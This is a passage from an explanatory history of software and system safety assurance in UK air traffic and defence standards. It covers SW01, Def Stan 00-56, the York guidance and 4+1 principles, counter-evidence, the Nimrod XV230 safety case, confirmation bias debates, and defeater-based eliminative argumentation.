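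If the target is one failure in 1,000 hours, the processor has to run for 3,000 hours, or about four months, without failing. A target of one in 10,000 hours takes nearly three and a half years, and one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. If the processor fails once during that last test, the total rises to about 54 years.

A company could instead run 34 processors for a year, but only if each handled a different, realistic stream of traffic. Thirty-four copies of the program given the same inputs would tend to behave the same way, so they would provide little more information than one. During the test, nobody could change the software in a way that might affect its reliability.

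Service experience can provide many more hours, though a new product will not have built up such a record. The Civil Aviation Authority gives the example of 50 systems that have each run for two years with no dangerous failure, or 100 years in total. By the same calculation, this would support a rate of about one dangerous failure in 290,000 hours, provided the 50 systems and their surroundings were similar enough to the new one.

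In 2001, Penny and colleagues thought that tests could convincingly demonstrate an average time between failures only if it was below about 100,000 hours. The Authority's 2010 guidance set a limit ten times stricter, at one failure in 10,000 hours, citing a "significant body of academic work". The stricter limit is easier to defend, since few suppliers could spend 34 years testing to the 2001 limit, or find enough realistic traffic to shorten the test by running many systems at once.

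### Off-the-shelf equipment

By the time of the 2010 guidance, the Civil Aviation Authority had found that everybody agreed with the principles of SW01 but providers did not know how to meet its objectives. It believed most providers could not fully meet them with the evidence their current practices produced. For off-the-shelf equipment, it therefore offered ready-made arguments that a provider could adapt, with tables showing which evidence would be acceptable.

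The guidance divides equipment according to its strictest safety requirement. If this is no stricter than one failure in 10,000 hours, and the provider can test all the relevant behaviour from outside, the provider can treat the equipment as a "black box", without a separate argument about the software inside. If the requirement is stricter than that, but no stricter than one failure in 100,000 hours, the provider needs design documents from the supplier and, nearly always, an argument about the software. For anything stricter, the guidance does not apply and the provider must find another way to satisfy SW01.

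Providers add up points for their evidence. In the less demanding case, they need 100 points for integrity, meaning confidence that failures will be rare enough, and another 100 for showing that the equipment does what it should. In the more demanding case, a supplier's development process can earn up to 30 integrity points, its key staff's expertise up to 20, and its years in the market up to 15. The provider must still test every safety function at the factory or on site, whatever points this evidence earns.

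Awarding points for experienced staff fits poorly with SW01's original aim of getting evidence about the product itself. The Authority acknowledged in 2010 that its method was largely subjective and based on existing practice, and planned to make it more objective in stages. Like the Ministry of Defence, which eventually reissued 00-55, the Authority had let suppliers choose their own methods and then had to tell many of them how to do so.

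The black box method also depends on a safety margin. In the Authority's illustration, the overall risk becomes unacceptable if a piece of equipment fails more than once in 100 hours, but nobody can be certain that it will stay within that limit. The provider therefore sets a stricter target of one failure in 1,000 hours if it expects high confidence in its evidence, one in 10,000 for medium confidence and one in 100,000 for low confidence. With the strictest target, the evidence could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 before the equipment reached the limit. This is a sensible way to use weak evidence, but the Authority admitted that the assumed relationship between risk, failure frequency and confidence "cannot be objectively confirmed".

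### Borrowing in both directions

The Authority quoted Def Stan 00-56 to support this part of its guidance. According to an extract from the guidance in Part 2, a numerical claim that needs only low confidence may be too optimistic by up to a factor of 100. The Authority also quoted the interim Issue 3 on how hard it is to demonstrate failure rates below one in 10,000 hours by tests, analysis or experience alone. The defence standard therefore did influence air traffic guidance, but this happened after 2004 and affected the advice on how to meet SW01, whose objectives were already in force.

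Whether SW01 influenced the 2004 rewrite of Def Stan 00-56 is harder to establish. The best evidence is the statement by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra that they contributed ideas to both documents. They had an interest in saying so, but they would also have known whether it was true. Their statement does not show whether the Ministry's drafters also worked from the text of SW01.

The contents of the two documents do not settle the question. Both require arguments supported by evidence, with more evidence when the risk is higher. SW01's secondary arguments resemble the diverse evidence in 00-56, but Adelard had recommended independent arguments in 1998, and the 1997 version of 00-55 also included them. The defence standard could therefore have included all of this without drawing on SW01. SW01's most distinctive feature, its five evidence levels, is not in 00-56, whose guidance offers only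 an optional scale of high, medium and low for safety integrity requirements.

SW01 and Issue 3 of the defence standard are most likely related documents with some of the same authors. The older defence standards and Adelard's work contributed to SW01, and people who worked on both documents then brought their experience of writing SW01 to Issue 3, though it is uncertain how much that experience contributed.

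### The European rules and the position today

European rules on the same subject followed eleven months after SW01, when EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, issued a requirement called ESARR 6 in November 2003. It covers software safety assurance systems, the term used in the second edition, *ESARR 6* (2010), for the arrangements an organisation uses to make sure that its software risks are acceptable. In May 2008 the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* (2008) made such a system a legal requirement for air navigation service providers.

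SW01 remained in use alongside the European law. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019), a later edition of CAP 670, states that providers who meet SW01's objectives will satisfy Article 3 of the regulation, which covers general safety requirements. The two sets of requirements must therefore be very similar in substance. The European rules came late enough to have drawn on SW01, but the similarity could also come from people who worked on both or from older standards.

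Article 4, on the assurance system itself, was more demanding. To comply fully through SW01, a provider had to make the guidance on evidence and AELs compulsory within its own organisation. European law thus made much of SW01's optional guidance mandatory for providers that chose this route. By 2019 the Authority had also removed the two defence standards from SW01's introduction but kept IEC 61508 and the aircraft guideline DO-178B.

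The European Commission replaced Regulation 482/2008 with Regulation 2017/373, a much broader set of rules for air traffic management, and the repeal took effect in January 2020. The UK kept its own version of the new regulation after leaving the European Union. The Civil Aviation Authority still applies it, and in January 2026 issued a revised checklist for providers, *UK Regulation 2017/373 Compliance Matrix Annex III Part OR*.

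SW01 nevertheless appears to remain in force in the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority lists the 2019 edition of CAP 670 as current, subject to later amendments. One of its amendments, *CAP 670 SA 2022/01* (2022), removed the part on human resources. Another, *ATM Regulatory Compliance and Interoperability* (2023), refers to a "continuing requirement" to show compliance with the relevant parts of CAP 670. The Authority also lists its 2010 guidance on off-the-shelf equipment as current. But the 2019 text of SW01 explains how to comply with a European regulation that no longer exists, so providers have to work out how the old objectives fit with the newer law.

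## How did engineers turn the standard's goals into a method for software?

Contractors working to the 2007 edition of Def Stan 00-56 had to argue that their software was safe, but they had little guidance on when the argument and evidence were good enough. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, says many projects felt this lack. It gives the example of the Chinook Mark 3, a transport helicopter whose project team had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The paper does not describe the difficulties, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the standard and how much from the software itself.

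The Ministry of Defence asked the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, a research programme it funded, to write the missing guidance. In response, Menon, Hawkins and McDermid wrote the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software*, which they released in August 2009. It covers software from the choice of supplier to initial acceptance, and leaves its period in service to later work.

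The guidance is for the managers who accept a safety case and the engineers who write its argument. It gives programmers no instructions on how to develop software, because Menon and colleagues thought such instructions would go against the goal-based approach of 00-56.

### Four things to show

Suppose a helicopter's cockpit display must warn the crew when fuel is low. Under the 2009 guidance, the argument for the display's software has to cover four aspects.

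Three of the four aspects, validity, satisfaction and traceability, have the same names as objectives in SW01 and much the same meaning. For instance, a requirement to give the warning at 50 kg of fuel is not valid if the crew needs 200 kg to reach a landing site. Traceability links each requirement to the hazard behind it and to the code. The fourth aspect, quality, requires the software and its development process to have the basic properties that make the other evidence believable. For example, the program must not crash by dividing by zero, and the team must know which version it tested.

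Quality therefore includes SW01's objective of configuration consistency. Only SW01's objective about interference from other functions has no obvious counterpart.

Menon and colleagues do not acknowledge SW01 in their overview, which cites only the 2009 guidance, the defence standard and a railway safety handbook. The York group did know the air traffic rules. *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, a paper by Hawkins and Kelly from the same research programme, cites CAP 670, which contains SW01, but only as an example of guidance on types of evidence.

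However, the scheme may have come from York. In about 2002, *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, already required a software argument to cover validation, satisfaction and traceability. They wrote that an early version of their ideas "underlies" SW01, which fits with York Software Ltd's part in the first version of SW01. McDermid and Kelly also co-wrote the overview of the 2009 guidance, so they were probably reusing their own scheme. But their claim about SW01 is a single sentence from people with an interest in it, and SW01 also drew on Adelard's work.

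### Accepting the argument

Managers decide whether a safety argument is acceptable, with advice from specialists such as an independent safety adviser. They may have to decide several times, because the contractor reports on the safety case throughout development.

The argument must cover all four aspects for every safety requirement and justify its assumptions. It must also identify every assurance deficit, meaning a gap in knowledge that lowers justified confidence in a safety claim, and explain why the gap is acceptable. The contractor must have searched for counter-evidence. The evidence must be relevant, trustworthy and diverse, and managers must be able to see how the contractor gathered it. Managers can compare the argument and evidence with safety cases from similar projects.

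The decision has four possible outcomes. If the argument meets the criteria, development continues. If it has an unjustified gap but the contractor knows how to deal with it, development continues with the extra work added to the plan. For the fuel warning, the missing evidence might be flight recordings that will arrive next month. If the contractor can close the gap only by changing or repeating earlier work, such as tests run on the wrong version of the software, it has to do that before development continues.

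The fourth outcome is to "terminate the process", which applies when nobody has a strategy for reducing the gap enough. The project then enters a "containment" phase, in which managers try to rescue it instead of cancelling it immediately. They can add checks beyond the original plan, or halt development until the contractor has reduced the gap. If the software team cannot do any more, managers can reduce the risk elsewhere in the system, for instance with a separate low-fuel light, provided the other suppliers agree. If that fails too, they consider changing how or where the helicopter will use the software. They might require a much larger fuel reserve for every flight.

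### How large a gap can stand?

Assurance deficits are almost inevitable because nobody can know everything relevant to a piece of software's safety. Menon and colleagues wanted contractors to state these deficits openly so that they and the Ministry could discuss which ones mattered.

While building the safety argument, the contractor looks for gaps each time it words a claim, makes an assumption or selects a piece of evidence. It judges the impact of each gap by considering first how much the overall argument depends on the claim, and then how much the missing information could change confidence in that claim.

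The next step sorts gaps into three categories borrowed from the ALARP test for risk. A gap is intolerable if it could affect safety so much that no cost saving can justify leaving it open. It is broadly acceptable if its effect is negligible, in which case it needs no more work. A gap between these two is potentially tolerable, and may stay open only if the cost of closing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. Menon and colleagues call the result ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable".

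Suppose the team has tested the fuel warning software only with steady sensor signals. In flight the fuel sloshes and the signal jumps, so nobody knows whether the warning will still work. The claim is important, but the crew also has an independent fuel gauge, so the team classes the gap as potentially tolerable.

In an example with invented numbers, the team estimates a 10% chance that sloshing fuel makes the warning fail. If it does, the expected harm over the life of the fleet is £2 million, so leaving the gap open has an expected cost of £200,000. For £10,000, the team could run recordings from earlier flights through the software. If the software passed, that chance would fall to 0.5% and the expected cost to £10,000, so the recordings are well worth buying.

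Special flight trials could remove the remaining doubt, but they would cost £150,000, fifteen times the value of the harm they could prevent. The team may leave this last gap open if it explains why in the safety case.

On a helicopter without the second gauge, the expected harm from the same fault might be £40 million. The 0.5% chance remaining after the recordings would then have an expected cost of £200,000, so the team should pay for the flight trials. Menon and colleagues therefore insist that nobody can judge a gap without considering the particular system.

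The method gives contractors a reason to stop collecting evidence, which the word "commensurate" in 00-56 did not. Its weakness is that the team has to estimate the importance of something it does not know. The 10% in the example is a guess, and a contractor short of money may guess low. Menon and colleagues thought a qualitative judgement would often be more useful than a formal calculation. That avoids false precision but makes an optimistic judgement harder for the Ministry to challenge.

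Unlike a safeguard, the extra information from the recordings makes a helicopter safer only if somebody fixes the faults it reveals.

### Reasons to believe a test report

Hawkins and Kelly's paper describes a way to find gaps in a particular item of evidence. An engineer asks whether that type of evidence can support the claim at all, whether this particular item can, and whether they can trust the item to be what it appears to be.

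For a set of tests on the fuel warning, the answer to the first question is a qualified yes. The tests can show that the warning appears in the cases the team tried, but those cases may not trigger everything the software can do. On the second question, the team might have tested the wrong version of the software or too few conditions.

Hawkins and Kelly answer the third question by examining the people, tools, instructions and test cases used in the work and asking how each could have gone wrong. The testers may lack the necessary skills, or they may be the same people who wrote the software. Somebody may have entered the wrong expected result. If the test sheet wrongly gives 50 kg as the warning level, software with the same mistake will pass.

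The contractor can deal with a weakness by adding different evidence for the claim, such as an analysis of the code. It can also add backing evidence that the original tests were sound, such as an audit of the test team. Weaver and colleagues had already distinguished direct evidence from backing evidence, as SW01 does.

By 2012 the York researchers were dividing the whole argument in a similar way. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins and Kelly, took up an earlier proposal to separate the risk argument from the confidence argument. The risk argument covers how the contractor controls what the software contributes to hazards. The confidence argument covers why the risk argument and its evidence are good enough to believe. For example, the claim that a warning appears within two seconds belongs in the risk argument, while the claim that the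 testers were independent of the programmers belongs in the confidence argument. An assessor can then follow the safety reasoning and check the test team's qualifications separately.

Hawkins and Kelly wrote the framework for large defence projects that buy software from many suppliers. On earlier projects, suppliers had often claimed their software was safe without showing why, or had not understood how it could contribute to an accident. The company assembling the ship or aircraft then had to do a lot of expensive extra work. The framework requires this company to tell each supplier, early on, which hazards the software could contribute to and how critical each contribution is on a four-level scale.

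Higher levels require more confidence. At the lowest level, some doubt may remain about whether the software always meets its safety requirements, as long as the contractor expects no violations in normal operation. At the highest, Hawkins and Kelly ask for "absolute assurance" and "no uncertainty". This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 guidance, which started from the premise that certainty about software is not normally possible. A supplier that took the highest level literally could probably never meet it.

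### Fitting civil standards to 00-56

A supplier that already works to a civil standard would like to reuse its evidence for a defence contract. In *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 and Civil Standards*, Evans and Kelly (2008) examined how far civil standards mapped onto the defence requirements. They considered the industrial standard IEC 61508 and the aircraft software guideline DO-178B, along with DO-178B's companion documents ARP4754 and ARP4761, which cover aircraft systems and their safety assessment.

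Evans and Kelly first reduced the 2007 edition of 00-56 to four principles: the contractor must manage hazards and risks; the level of evidence must be proportionate to the system's risk and complexity; the arguments must be focused, reasoned and traceable; and the contractor must have a system for managing safety. Evans and Kelly then assessed the civil standards against each principle.

DO-178B's graded objectives fit the second principle fairly well. They fit the third less well, because a company can meet them without writing an argument that connects the evidence to a hazard.

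A year after the mapping, Menon and colleagues still planned to add advice on using DO-178B to comply with 00-56. In their 2012 framework, Hawkins and Kelly let suppliers use DO-178B or IEC 61508 but expected the resulting evidence to have gaps. Suppliers had to show how their work under the civil standard addressed each of Hawkins and Kelly's principles, and to produce any missing evidence.

### From four aspects to "4+1" principles

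In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly provide reusable outlines for software safety arguments, which Hawkins first drafted in December 2008. They build on the York group's earlier set, by Weaver, but criticise it for concentrating on known ways in which software can fail. Weaver's set also dealt with traceability at a single point in the argument, whereas the new outlines address it at each level of design, from the general requirements down to the code. At each level, the contractor asks whether it has carried the requirements down correctly and whether its design decisions have introduced new hazards.

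In 2013, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly turned both questions into general principles. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* set out what they considered the unchanging core of any software safety justification and illustrated the principles with real failures.

The first principle is that safety requirements must address how the software contributes to the hazards of the whole system. American regulators had received reports of infusion pumps that registered one key press as several, so a nurse who entered a rate of 10 ml an hour might give a patient 100. Engineers working from a general requirement for correct software might never consider this failure.

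The second is that engineers must preserve a requirement's intent when they break it into more detailed ones. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. To prevent the crew from using the spoilers and thrust reversers in the air, the software checked that the aircraft was on the ground. It allowed the spoilers if there was enough weight on both main landing gears or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, but it allowed the thrust reversers only if there was enough weight on both gears. The aircraft touched down banked to the right, with weight on one side, and its wheel slid on the water without spinning fast enough. The software met its detailed requirements, but the aircraft did not slow down in time and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

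An engineer could have traced each of those detailed requirements to the sensible rule above it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore wanted reasons to believe that the detailed requirements would still serve the original rule's purpose, as well as a record of where each requirement came from.

The third principle is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software shut down the descent engines too early. The engineers had not adequately tested how it handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

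The fourth is that engineers must identify and deal with hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not anticipate. On a Boeing 777 flying from Perth in 2005, an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier began sending false data to the autopilot. The software had ignored the broken device and used a backup, but each restart erased its record of the fault. When the backup failed too, the software started using the broken accelerometer again. The pilot had to disconnect the autopilot and return to Perth.

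The last principle applies to the other four, which is why Hawkins and colleagues numbered it "4+1" instead of five. Confidence in them must be "commensurate to the contribution of the software to system risk". The 777's main flight computer needed the highest level of assurance because nothing else could control the aircraft if it failed. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, so the engineers needed less confidence in the computerised one.

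The table compares the principles with the earlier schemes. The matches are approximate, especially in the fourth and fifth rows.

| What the contractor must show | SW01, 2002 | York guidance, 2009 | York framework, 2012 | York principles, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are right | Validity | Validity | Validity | 1 |
| They survive detailed design | Traceability | Traceability | Decomposition | 2 |
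| The software meets them | Satisfaction | Satisfaction | Satisfaction | 3 |
| It does nothing else dangerous | Non-interference | Quality | Hazardous behaviour; errors | 4 |
| The evidence is for the right version | Configuration consistency | Quality | No separate principle | No separate principle |
| Confidence is high enough | Evidence levels | Assurance deficits | Criteria for four levels | 4+1 |

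Hawkins and colleagues derived the principles from existing standards and good practice, so they expected to find most of them in DO-178C (the successor to DO-178B), IEC 61508 and the car standard ISO 26262. All three standards cover the third principle well. They cover the fourth least well, because they treat hazard analysis as a job for the people designing the whole system. Programmers have to show that the software is correct, but not to look for new hazards as they design it. The standards also differ in how they relate the confidence required to the risk. DO-178 concentrates on how severe a failure would be, IEC 61508 on how much the software has to reduce the risk, and ISO 26262 also considers whether a driver could keep control.

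### The York authors and their later work

The York methods did not replace older practice in defence. When the Ministry decided to reissue 00-55, Jolliffe mentioned unsuccessful attempts to help software suppliers, and the 2009 guidance was probably one of them. Standish's *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (2020) still described the traditional method as following a development process and checking the result against set objectives. The Ministry's science laboratory sponsored his doctoral research, which included a tool for combining different kinds of evidence. He tried the tool on defence case studies and concluded that diverse evidence could achieve compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach.

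The ideas lasted longer at York, where the same few people kept developing them. Kelly worked on the scheme from Weaver's time until the 2013 principles. Hawkins, a former safety engineer at BAE Systems, co-wrote the 2009 guidance and each of the later York papers. Habli had joined them by 2010, when they published *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), which relates software assurance to the reliability targets for a whole system. *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) uses the 4+1 principles as a basis for writing safety arguments.

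Hawkins and Habli later co-wrote AMLAS, York's 2021 method for assuring machine learning, with new colleagues. They also wrote SACE, its companion for whole autonomous systems, with McDermid and others. Two of the three people who wrote the 2009 defence guidance therefore also worked on York's methods for autonomous systems, so they probably brought ideas from the defence work with them. But York researchers had set out validation, satisfaction and traceability by about 2002, so those three ideas could have reached the later methods even without the Ministry's 2004 standard.

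## When did standards begin to ask for evidence against the safety claim?

Counter-evidence is evidence that a system may not meet its safety requirements, such as a failed test or a fault report from another ship with the same equipment. Under the 2009 York guidance, contractors were expected to search for it, but the mandatory part of the 2007 edition of Def Stan 00-56, the standard they were working to, never uses the word.

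That edition did cover contrary evidence from systems already in use. Under clause 13.6, the contractor must analyse in-service data to "validate, and strengthen where appropriate" the safety case. If the data "may refute" the argument or evidence, the contractor must find out what is true and, if the safety case is wrong, act to keep the system safe. The Ministry of Defence required the same kind of analysis for defects, accidents and near misses, including those on similar systems.

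These clauses mainly set out how the contractor should react to counter-evidence. The contractor has to investigate if a crew reports that the ammunition hoist moved while the hatch was open, but without such a report, clause 13.6 does not oblige the contractor to try to make that happen. The standard also requires a hazard analysis, but engineers use that to find ways the hoist could injure somebody. Searching for counter-evidence means looking for signs that the safeguards against those injuries do not work.

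Menon and colleagues wanted contractors to present evidence that they had searched for counter-evidence, even if they found none, and to assess how anything they found affected the safety argument. Managers were to check this whenever they judged the argument or a plan to rescue a troubled project. The 2003 air traffic guidance had not called for such a search.

### What Issue 8 requires

By October 2023, the mandatory text covered counter-evidence. Clause 9.10.2 of Issue 8 requires the contractor to carry out engineering activities "capable of detecting counter-evidence". The contractor must also identify the most effective methods for showing that requirements are met or for providing counter-evidence, and record them in its safety management plan. A reader who starts from the safety case report, which summarises the safety case, should be able to find any counter-evidence the contractor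 has identified.

The word "capable" matters because some tests would pass even if the safety claim were false. If engineers test the hoist's interlock only with the hatch closed, the hoist will run normally whether or not the interlock works.

According to the Ministry of Defence's notes to Issue 8, counter-evidence can come from incidents, accidents, engineering work or changes in the operating environment. If the designers have misread a requirement, the contractor's own reviews should catch the mistake. An accident in service may mean that those reviews were not good enough. The clause does not specify who should look for counter-evidence, so the engineers who designed an interlock may also be the ones who try to prove that it fails.

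Another note covers systems, such as autonomous ones, that may behave unexpectedly because of their design. The contractor should analyse unexpected behaviour to decide whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence. For example, a driverless supply truck that leaves the track and goes round a dry patch of ground may have found a better route, or it may have mistaken a shadow for a ditch. A contractor that always assumes the first explanation will never record such behaviour as counter-evidence.

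The word entered the mandatory text between Issue 5 and Issue 8. GlobalSpec, a seller of standards, dates Issue 5 to January 2014. Issue 7 probably contained the same clause as a recommendation, since Issue 8 mainly changed "should" to "shall". The optional guidance to the 2004 and 2007 editions may have used the word earlier.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of a type in service since 1979, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review of the accident, later told the nuclear industry in a speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in the lower fuselage, where the crew could not reach the fire and there was no automatic system to put it out. An earlier board of inquiry thought the fuel had escaped during air-to-air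 refuelling, according to *Nimrod Review*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

The aircraft manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry's Nimrod project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. By then the aircraft had been flying for more than twenty years. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

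*The Nimrod Review* was published on 28 October 2009. In an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers". BAE Systems had left much of the hazard analysis unfinished, with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company misled the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004 into thinking it had completed the task properly.

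According to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary by the safety consultancy Risktec, many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and producing the safety case became a tick-box exercise. To someone who assumes the aircraft is safe, an open hazard looks like unfinished paperwork. A team that thought it might be dangerous would have had more reason to ask why so many hazards were still open, and to start with the ones that could destroy the aircraft.

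Counter-evidence also arrived while there was still time to use it. In November 2004, a duct of the type involved in the fire ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Aerossurance reports that the review said this should have been a "wake up call". A rupture does not prove that fuel will reach the duct, but it was a good reason to recheck every claim in the safety case that depended on the duct.

The review also describes severe financial pressure on the Ministry between 1998 and 2006, in a chapter titled *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*. The Defence Logistics Organisation, the part of the Ministry that supported equipment in service, had a goal of cutting its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06, and was also going through repeated reorganisations. A team short of time and staff may leave hazards open even if it doesn't assume the aircraft is safe.

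The Nimrod safety case is a poor test of Issue 3, the 2004 standard. The Ministry of Defence kept Issue 2 in force until mid-December 2004, so most of the work on the safety case, including the 2004 handover meetings, probably took place before Issue 3 existed.

The review cannot have been the source of York's demand for a search for counter-evidence either, because York had released its guidance two months earlier. Such a search was also not the main theme of Haddon-Cave's proposals for better safety cases. Risktec lists his six principles, which say that safety cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases". The new name might remind people to look for risks, but a short and readable document can still leave out the evidence against its safety claim.

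### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to read doubtful evidence the same way. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011, although MIT's archive gives the year as 2016), she says that an engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is safe. She would prefer engineers to try to show how it could be unsafe.

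The regulator may develop the same habit. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, summarised this part of Leveson's argument in a 2014 System Safety mailing list thread titled *NYTimes*. A regulator who reads a well-organised argument for safety may adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it, even though the regulator's job is to challenge them.

Leveson's critics often cite the Nimrod accident, and so do her supporters. Haddon-Cave's review of the accident condemned a culture of "paper safety", but *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that he also found that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* leaves out this second finding and says only that the report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. The accident is therefore strong evidence that a bad safety case can reassure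 people who should be worried, but much weaker evidence that the Ministry would have been better off without safety cases.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, objected that the bias should then affect other systems of approval too. In American civil aviation, the regulator authorises certain engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturers, to approve technical data on its behalf. Ladkin asked on the same list why these engineers did not suffer from confirmation bias "in spades". They have similar reasons to want a favourable answer, yet the industry has a good safety record. One possible reply is that they work from a fixed set of objectives, so a manufacturer cannot omit the evidence it would rather not collect.

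Another contribution to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), disputes the term "confirmation bias". Leveson argues that regulators who review a safety case are more likely to approve an unsafe system than those who check for specific precautions. Even if that is true, the cause need not be the psychological habit the term originally described. The writer knew assessors who worked with safety cases, and companies that presented the same material for the same equipment under both regimes, and saw no sign of "a systematic bias". This is useful testimony from someone with experience, but people are not good at noticing a bias they share with their colleagues.

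Kelly does not seem to have answered Leveson directly, but his case for safety cases bears on her charge. In lecture slides from the same year as her paper, Kelly (2011) pointed out that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and that prescriptive rules often come without the reasons behind them. People make assumptions and judgements when they produce evidence under any regime, and Kelly wanted them to state these openly and argue for them. An engineer who assumes that a duct will stay cool may be just as biased under a checklist, but an argument gives others a chance to see the assumption and object to it.

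Other York researchers, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, have since accepted that confirmation bias is a credible concern, though they argue in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises. Their concession carries some weight because they have spent much of their careers developing safety cases. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

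If Hobbs is right, asking engineers to be more objective will not help much. Giving them, or somebody else, the job of finding fault may work better. Rae suggested on the mailing list that engineers ask which tests would reveal the problem if the system lacked the properties it needed. In a reply from Adelard in *Safety Cases*, Bishop agreed, writing that certainty may be impossible but that trying and failing to falsify a claim can increase confidence in it. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for "independent confidence building measures", which are checks by people separate from the supplier that could in principle disprove the claim that the system is acceptable.

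The nuclear approach addresses Leveson's criticism better than a clause like 9.10.2 does, because it changes who examines the safety case as well as what they look for. It also costs more, and a contractor building a small piece of equipment may not be able to pay a second team to look for flaws in its work, so it needs a way to find its own mistakes.

### Three ways to attack one claim

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* explains that Toulmin's model of argument includes "rebuttals", exceptions that show when a claim might not be true. Most safety arguments in GSN or CAE nevertheless contained only reasons to believe the claim. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard added an optional extension for diagramming challenges to an argument.

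A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. The idea comes largely from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied how new information can overturn a previously reasonable belief. Safety engineers use three names for defeaters, depending on which part of the argument is in doubt.

Suppose an aircraft has a hot air pipe running beneath a fuel tank. The contractor claims that fuel leaking into the bay around the pipe will not catch fire. Its evidence is an inspector's record that insulation covers the whole pipe. Its reasoning is that fuel can ignite only by touching bare hot metal, so a fully covered pipe cannot start a fire.

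A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For example, a mechanic might find scorch marks in the same bay on another aircraft, which suggests that something there has burned. The marks do not show which part of the contractor's argument is wrong, but if burning fuel caused them, the claim is false.

An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence for a claim. For example, the inspector used a torch and a mirror and could not see the underside of the pipe. The insulation may still be complete, but the inspection record is now only weak evidence that it is.

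An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. The inspector may be right that the insulation is complete, but if it soaks up fuel, the fuel will sit against the hot pipe and may ignite. This doubt would remain even if every inspection were perfect.

The contractor has to deal with each doubt differently. A laboratory could examine the scorch marks, and might find that a heat gun burned the paint during a repair. A camera on a flexible tube could show the underside of the pipe. Engineers could soak a sample of the insulation in fuel and heat it to the highest temperature the pipe reaches. If the sample catches fire, the contractor has to change the design, perhaps by fitting a cover that fuel cannot get through, and then test the new cover.

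### Counting the doubts removed

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, set out a method called eliminative argumentation in a 2015 report, following earlier papers. The contractor lists reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, rather than collecting reasons to believe it, as in an ordinary safety case. It then tries to eliminate the defeaters, becoming more confident in the claim as it succeeds.

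The method draws on an old idea about evidence, usually credited to Francis Bacon. A hundred inspections that all find the insulation complete don't address the problem of soaked insulation, however much support they seem to give. The contractor would learn more from one test that could have set the sample alight but did not.

The result is a pair of numbers. If the contractor has identified three doubts about the fire claim and eliminated two of them, its confidence is 2|3, read as "two out of three". This is a count of the known doubts that the contractor has removed, not a 67% chance that the claim is true. After the contractor has fitted and tested the new cover, the score becomes 3|3.

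Suppose a reviewer then notices an electric pump in the bay and asks whether a spark from it could ignite the fuel. The score falls to 3|4, although the aircraft is as safe as before. The lower score is reasonable because the contractor has learned of a danger it had overlooked, and its earlier confidence was too high.

The score can also reward contractors for not looking for doubts. A contractor that thinks of only one doubt and removes it has a perfect 1|1, while a more careful competitor that removes nine out of ten still has one to explain. Counting also gives a doubt about a smudged signature the same weight as a doubt about a fire, unless somebody judges their importance separately. The list of doubts is therefore more useful than the score. A reviewer can read it and ask what is missing, which is harder to do with a list of successful tests.

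Eliminating a doubt usually means producing more evidence, which somebody can also doubt. For example, the laboratory that heated the insulation may have used the wrong fuel, or tested a fresh sample when the insulation on the aircraft is twenty years old. The contractor has to continue until the remaining doubts are too slight to matter and, as with the York guidance on assurance deficits, somebody still has to judge when that is.

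### Assurance 2.0

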